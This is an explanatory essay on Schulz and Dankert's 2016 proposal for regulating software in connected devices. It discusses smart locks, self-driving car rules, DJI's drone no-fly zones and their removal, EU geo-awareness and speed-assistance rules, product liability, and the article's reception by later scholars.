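German courts have given online companies a legal basis for part of this power by drawing on the householder's right, under which owners decide who may enter their property and who must leave. German criminal law protects this right by punishing trespass. According to Schulz and Dankert, it is settled case law that the provider of a chatroom or forum may exclude users who break its terms of use. They cite decisions by courts in Cologne and Munich, published in 2000 and 2007.

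Schulz and Dankert then ask what would happen if this reasoning were applied back to physical space. The householder's right, which lets people control their own homes, would belong to whoever runs the software. The owner of a smart home would then have to follow the rules of the company that designed its system, at least for the home's communications. They suggest that the same could happen with cars and cities.

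They cite no court that has gone this far, and a court would have good reason to refuse. A forum belongs to its operator, but the maker of a smart lock doesn't own the house, which belongs to the resident or a landlord. The maker has at most a right over its software and servers. But if the lock needs the maker's server to open, a company that bars a customer from the server for breaking the terms of use also keeps the customer from opening the front door.

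### Why buyers' choice is not enough

Schulz and Dankert grant part of the case for private rules, and accept that in some areas such rules could replace government decisions. Companies can change their rules as quickly as the technology changes. Buyers can also "choose their authority", since anyone who dislikes the rules in one product can buy another.

Schulz and Dankert reply that choice depends on competition, which digital markets tend to lose. They point to Facebook, which had a huge market share and comparatively low customer satisfaction scores. If markets for connected devices concentrate in the same way, one maker could set the rules for a large part of society without any democratic mandate. It would also have no particular commercial reason to choose rules that society would agree to.

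Horton's experiment suggests another condition, which is that people know about the rule. A rival platform had a lower minimum wage at the time, but Horton found no sign that employers facing the highest minimum moved their jobs there. Nobody had told these employers about the minimum, so they could hardly have left in protest at it.

Buyers' choice does even less to protect people who buy nothing. A pedestrian cannot choose which cars other people drive, and the surveys suggest that buyers are reluctant to pay for a car that would sacrifice its occupants. A Mercedes representative once announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of pedestrians'. A German decree of June 2022 now forbids cars to favour their occupants' safety over other people's. Competition would probably have made the rule worse for pedestrians, since a maker could attract customers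 by promising to put occupants first.

### Source code and the "public affair"

Schulz and Dankert doubt that it would be enough to publish source code so that anyone could read it, as they can a statute. If Google revealed how its search ranking worked, people would use the information to manipulate the results, and if a car maker published its code, competitors could copy it. Even if companies did publish, only a small minority of people could understand complex code well enough to help shape it.

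The point about the small minority would also count against publishing statutes, since few people read them. Most rely on lawyers and journalists who do. A better reason for doubt is that a system trained on examples may contain no readable rule to publish. Upwork's workers and employers, however, did not need the code. One sentence announcing the wage floor would have been enough. The German act of 2021 relies partly on disclosure to a regulator. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can request data such as a car's speed, its location and the alternative manoeuvres open to it, particularly for research into accidents. Kriebitz and colleagues still think the act leaves a tension between transparency and safety unresolved.

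Schulz and Dankert ask when the software in things becomes a "public affair", but they do not answer the question. The answer matters because whoever decides a public affair has to respect human rights and the rule of law, and people expect transparency. Schulz and Dankert do not think that lawmakers can simply impose these principles on a company's code. They suggest looking at the weight of the interests at stake, and they expect health care and autonomous driving to qualify as public affairs.

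That test works for the car but less well for Upwork. A wage floor injures nobody physically, yet Germans regarded setting one as a matter for parliament. It would also help to ask whether the people affected could have known about the rule and avoided it. A pedestrian could not avoid the car's rule, and a worker in Horton's experiment could not know which jobs carried a floor. Someone who buys a thermostat with its limits printed on the box can do both, so the case for leaving that rule to the maker is much stronger.

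## Second-order regulation and how it was received

By second-order regulation, Schulz and Dankert mean legal rules that set "explicit boundaries and guidelines" for the makers of connected devices. The makers, rather than parliaments, would then write the software and the rules it applies to users. For example, an ordinary law requires pilots to keep drones away from airports, while a second-order rule specifies what manufacturers must make a drone do when a pilot flies there anyway.

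Second-order regulation does not remove the weakness Schulz and Dankert found in law. A company can ignore a statute just as a driver can, and they concede that law would still work only by psychic compulsion. They don't explain why compulsion should work better on makers. One possible reason is that there are far fewer makers than users, they sell openly, and they build the same rule into every copy, so an inspector who tests one drone learns how the whole model behaves. This advantage disappears when an owner tampers with the device, and ordinary law still has to apply to the user in that case.

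Schulz and Dankert would leave most product design to companies and have lawmakers use the method only where the software is a public affair. The first step would be to create "interfaces" between software engineers and experts in law, ethics and governance, so that people know enough to debate which software that is. They cite the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues as an example of such work.

Schulz and Dankert leave most of the mechanics open. They ask whether law should regulate the software itself, the standards behind it, the algorithms or the "maxims of coding", but they do not choose. The choice matters. If law regulates the software, an authority may have to approve each new version, which delays repairs. If it regulates standards, technical committees settle much of what the rule means in practice. A rule about algorithms might dictate how a drone compares its position with a map,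 and would soon be out of date. A maxim such as "warn the pilot when the position is uncertain" would last longer but leave more decisions to the manufacturer. They also do not say who would inspect the devices, or whether a device already sold must follow a rule made later. They acknowledge that much research remained to be done, calling the field "a new El Dorado for governance research".

### No-fly zones in drones

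Schulz and Dankert develop one example, a drone that will not fly into a forbidden area. Some manufacturers, including the Chinese company DJI, already built in such blocks voluntarily. Some months before Schulz and Dankert's article appeared, Fortune (2015) reported that DJI's system compared the drone's satellite position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot through an app and would not let the drone enter restricted airspace. DJI was also working with a start-up to add temporary bans, for instance over stadiums during events. A drone had crashed into the stands at that year's US Open tennis tournament.

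Schulz and Dankert would turn this voluntary practice into a duty. The law would define the zones and how drone makers put them into the code, and a drone could fly legally only with publicly curated maps on board. Landowners might also register their own preferences, such as allowing only delivery drones.

The drone example is easier than the problems it stands for. An airport boundary is a line on a map, so a machine can apply it without any judgment about fairness, and almost everyone agrees that hobby drones should stay off runways. A programmer who has to divide risk between a cyclist and a lorry has neither a clear boundary to apply nor such broad agreement.

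DJI has since removed the blocks. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January 2025 its apps in the United States would show official Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) data, and that the former no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones". The pilot now gets an alert and decides whether to fly on. DJI had started making the same change in Britain, Germany, France and Belgium in January 2024, and extended it to the remaining EU countries in January 2025.

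In a second post, DJI explained that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and that in more than ten years they had not chosen to mandate geofencing, the technical term for such blocks. They had preferred training, quick electronic permits and Remote ID, a signal that works like a number plate. DJI also maintained that its system had "always" been a tool for education and not for enforcement, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the fact that the system kept drones out of the zone.

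The most revealing reason was that a pilot could have a government permit and still be unable to take off. A pilot in the United States could get the FAA's approval to fly near an airport instantly but, according to DJI, still had to apply to the company, wait for a manual review and obtain an unlocking licence. These delays also affected public safety agencies on lifesaving work. DJI's airport zones did not always match the FAA's, because the company drew them from an international template. DJI's attempt to be careful produced a clearer case of private ordering in physical space than anything in the 2016 article.

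The withdrawal supports Schulz and Dankert in another way, because a company that adopts a safety rule voluntarily can also drop it. The effects of dropping it are less certain. DJI said there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe, but it was defending its own decision. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reported that a DJI drone weighing less than 250 grams had damaged the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires, but this happened the week before the change and so cannot have been caused by it. Engadget was concerned that such light models would lose their blocks even though their pilots could also switch off Remote ID.

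### A legal duty to warn

European law comes close to the publicly curated maps that Schulz and Dankert imagined. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) sets product rules for drones and remains in force in amended form. According to the text reproduced by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, certain drones must have a "geo-awareness function" with an interface for loading and updating official airspace limits. The legal definition on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's law portal, says this function uses data from member states to detect a potential breach of these limits and alert the pilot.

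So the drone must give a warning but doesn't have to stop. CEN's European standard *Aerospace series* (2026) sets minimum performance for the warning. It treats geofencing as optional, but sets requirements for how geofencing should interact with the flight controls if it is included.

These rules also suggest what law should attach to. The EU regulation prescribes a function, a standard gives makers a recognised way to show that they have provided it, and governments supply the zones as data. An authority can therefore close the airspace over a new prison by changing the data, without changing the software. This works because the rule is a boundary, which can be written as data much more easily than an instruction such as "drive considerately".

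In February 2026, after drones had disrupted airports, the European Commission considered going further. Its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* proposed assessing the technical conditions for future geofencing and raised the possibility of extending geo-awareness to all drones above 100 grams. According to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace, the plan's key actions include a legislative package, due by the third quarter of 2026, that would prevent drones from taking off without an operator's identification number.

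EASA put that idea into a draft, which DroneXL (2026) reported in June. Drones with Remote ID could not take off until someone had entered a valid registration number. This would be a constitutive rule in the article's sense, which the law would impose on the maker, although it governs who flies rather than where. DroneXL objected that a hostile operator will never enter a number, so the rule would mostly catch law-abiding hobbyists. The objection is convincing for spies and saboteurs, but the European Commission also lists negligent flying among the problems, and it describes geofencing only as a way to keep "compliant drones" from straying into sensitive areas by accident.

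According to DroneXL, the first changes could take effect from mid-2028, and the framework would not be fully operational before 2031. This is slow compared with the app update DJI used to change the behaviour of its American drones.

### Speed limits that a driver can exceed

The EU made a similar choice for cars. Its General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required intelligent speed assistance in all newly registered cars since July 2024. The system reads the limit from road signs or digital maps and alerts a driver who exceeds it, for example with a sound or pressure from the accelerator pedal. The driver can switch it off, but it comes back on at the next start. The driver can also exceed the limit while the system is on, and the regulation forbids manufacturers from preventing this.

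That last provision is second-order regulation of a kind Schulz and Dankert barely consider. They expect law to ensure that devices serve the public's rules, but here it also protects the user's ability to break one. The practical reason is that a camera can misread a sign, and a car that suddenly held to 30 kilometres an hour on a motorway would be dangerous. There may also be a political reason, since Congress's rejection of the seat-belt interlock in 1974 suggests that people resent being unable to disobey in their own cars. A determined speeder can still carry on, so police and fines remain necessary.

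Lawmakers were regulating manufacturers in this way before the article appeared. An EU regulation of April 2015 gave carmakers until 31 March 2018 to fit eCall, a system that phones a rescue centre after a crash and sends the most important information. Djeffal (2017) explains in *The Internet of Things and Public Administration* that the law limits eCall to that purpose and imposes strict duties to anonymise and delete data. But it lets manufacturers use the same sensors for further services without the strict limit on purpose. Legislators who regulate one function of a device may therefore leave its other functions to the manufacturer.

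All these laws, and Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving, resemble second-order regulation. No known source shows that any of them derives from Schulz and Dankert's proposal, and the eCall regulation cannot, because it predates the proposal.

### Who pays when a device fails

Schulz and Dankert rejected the idea that an autonomous car could itself be liable for a crash, because one can always trace its decisions back to a manufacturer. They thought that German law might shift liability towards manufacturers if it stayed the same, exposing them to costly lawsuits. The owner would also remain liable, as the person who increases the risk and enjoys the benefits. Schulz and Dankert expected makers of many other products to face the same pressure to take precautions, and insurers to develop new kinds of policy.

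Liability influences manufacturers without prescribing what they build. A company that expects to pay for crashes has a reason to write careful rules for its devices, but it may also choose whichever rules cost it least in court. People outside the company may not learn of that choice until someone is hurt. Liability is therefore not enough where society cares which rule a device follows.

When the article appeared, lawyers disagreed even about whether software was a product under the EU's 1985 product liability directive. A new directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software, whether it comes inside a device or separately, but exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A maker can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it comes from an update under the maker's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety.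 Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it probably was.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. For example, a resident locked out overnight by a faulty smart lock could not recover the cost of a hotel under the directive, but might be able to under contract law.

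### What scholars did with the article

Christian Djeffal, an early reader of the article, was a researcher at HIIG, where Schulz was a director. In a footnote, Djeffal lists the article among the first legal assessments of the Internet of Things. He then remarks that these assessments had not yet been discussed from the perspective of administrative law, his own subject.

Djeffal made more use of the article in German. His chapter *Leitlinien der Verwaltungsnovation und das Internet der Dinge*, on how new technology might reform public administration, cites it for the claims that the Internet of Things has regulative effects and that it could leave less room for law. The second claim sounds more pessimistic than Schulz and Dankert, who insist that law will survive.

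Djeffal's chapter then discusses street lamps that light up only when it is dark and somebody is near. Some can also measure noise, record free parking spaces or charge drones, and a common standard is meant to let towns combine lamps from different makers. Djeffal observes that law can use such technical regulation for its own purposes. This is very close to second-order regulation, but he cites the EU's data protection regulation for it, which requires organisations to design privacy into their systems.

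Djeffal also treats law as a possible reason for adopting a technology, as well as a way to limit it and shape its surroundings. In the English paper, Djeffal suggests that an authority with a duty to use the state of the art, as in environmental law, may have to install networked sensors. This role for law is mostly missing from the 2016 article, in which Schulz and Dankert write mainly about restraining device makers and say little about the state as a buyer of devices.

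Gritsenko and Wood (2022), in *Algorithmic governance*, approach the subject from political science. They classify ways of governing by whether somebody imposes the rules in advance and by how much continuing time and effort the governors spend. Police patrols for speeding drivers are hierarchical governance, with rules set in advance and constant effort. In "design-based governance" somebody also sets the rules in advance, but does so by arranging people's options, and little supervision is needed afterwards. Their classic example is the speed bump, which leaves drivers to brake or risk damaging their cars. The physicist Arthur Holly Compton designed it in 1953 to slow traffic near the university he headed.

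Gritsenko and Wood argue that algorithms push other kinds of governance towards design. In Britain, software recognises the number plate of a speeding car, and the registered keeper receives a fixed penalty that works rather like an invoice. The keeper can contest it in court. An officer at the roadside has considerable freedom in how to act, and the camera system removes most of it. Gritsenko and Wood conclude that algorithms make governing more efficient and reduce the discretion of those who govern. Schulz and Dankert have a similar worry about self-executing rules.

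Gritsenko and Wood cite the article only once, for the statement that since 2008 there has been a further shift towards automated tracking and control of car speeds. The article is weak support for this, because Schulz and Dankert document no such trend and mention speeding only to say that somebody might hack an autonomous car to make it drive too fast. Gritsenko and Wood also do not discuss second-order regulation. They say that they study algorithms as tools of governance, not the governance of algorithms.

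IDEAS, a bibliographic database for economics, has four entries for works that cite Schulz and Dankert's article. Two are versions of the same paper, by Héloïse Berkowitz and Antoine Souchaud, on organisations that act as intermediaries in regulating innovation. The others are Gritsenko and Wood's article and a 2025 paper on sustainable infrastructure by Ahmed Osama Daoud and colleagues. The list omits both texts by Djeffal, so it is incomplete and is weak evidence of how widely scholars have read Schulz and Dankert. Djeffal, like Gritsenko and Wood, cites them to support a general point and does not dispute their article.

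Schulz still holds that regulators need to understand the technology. On 19 November 2026, he chaired his last meeting of a German Commission for UNESCO committee, which discussed how media law should treat AI information systems. Germany's federal states plan rules for these systems in a new treaty on digital media. According to the Hans-Bredow-Institut (2026), where he is research director, Schulz said that anyone who wants to regulate them must know how they work and how people use them, and that lawmakers without this "sociotechnical knowledge" produce rules that don't achieve their aim.

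In 2016 Schulz and Dankert wanted engineers to meet experts in law, ethics and governance, partly to work out which software needed legal rules at all. The later remark gives more weight to users, whose habits none of those experts can simply look up. It also came later in the lawmaking process, when the states had already drafted their rules for AI information systems. The public consultation on that part of the draft had closed six days before the meeting.
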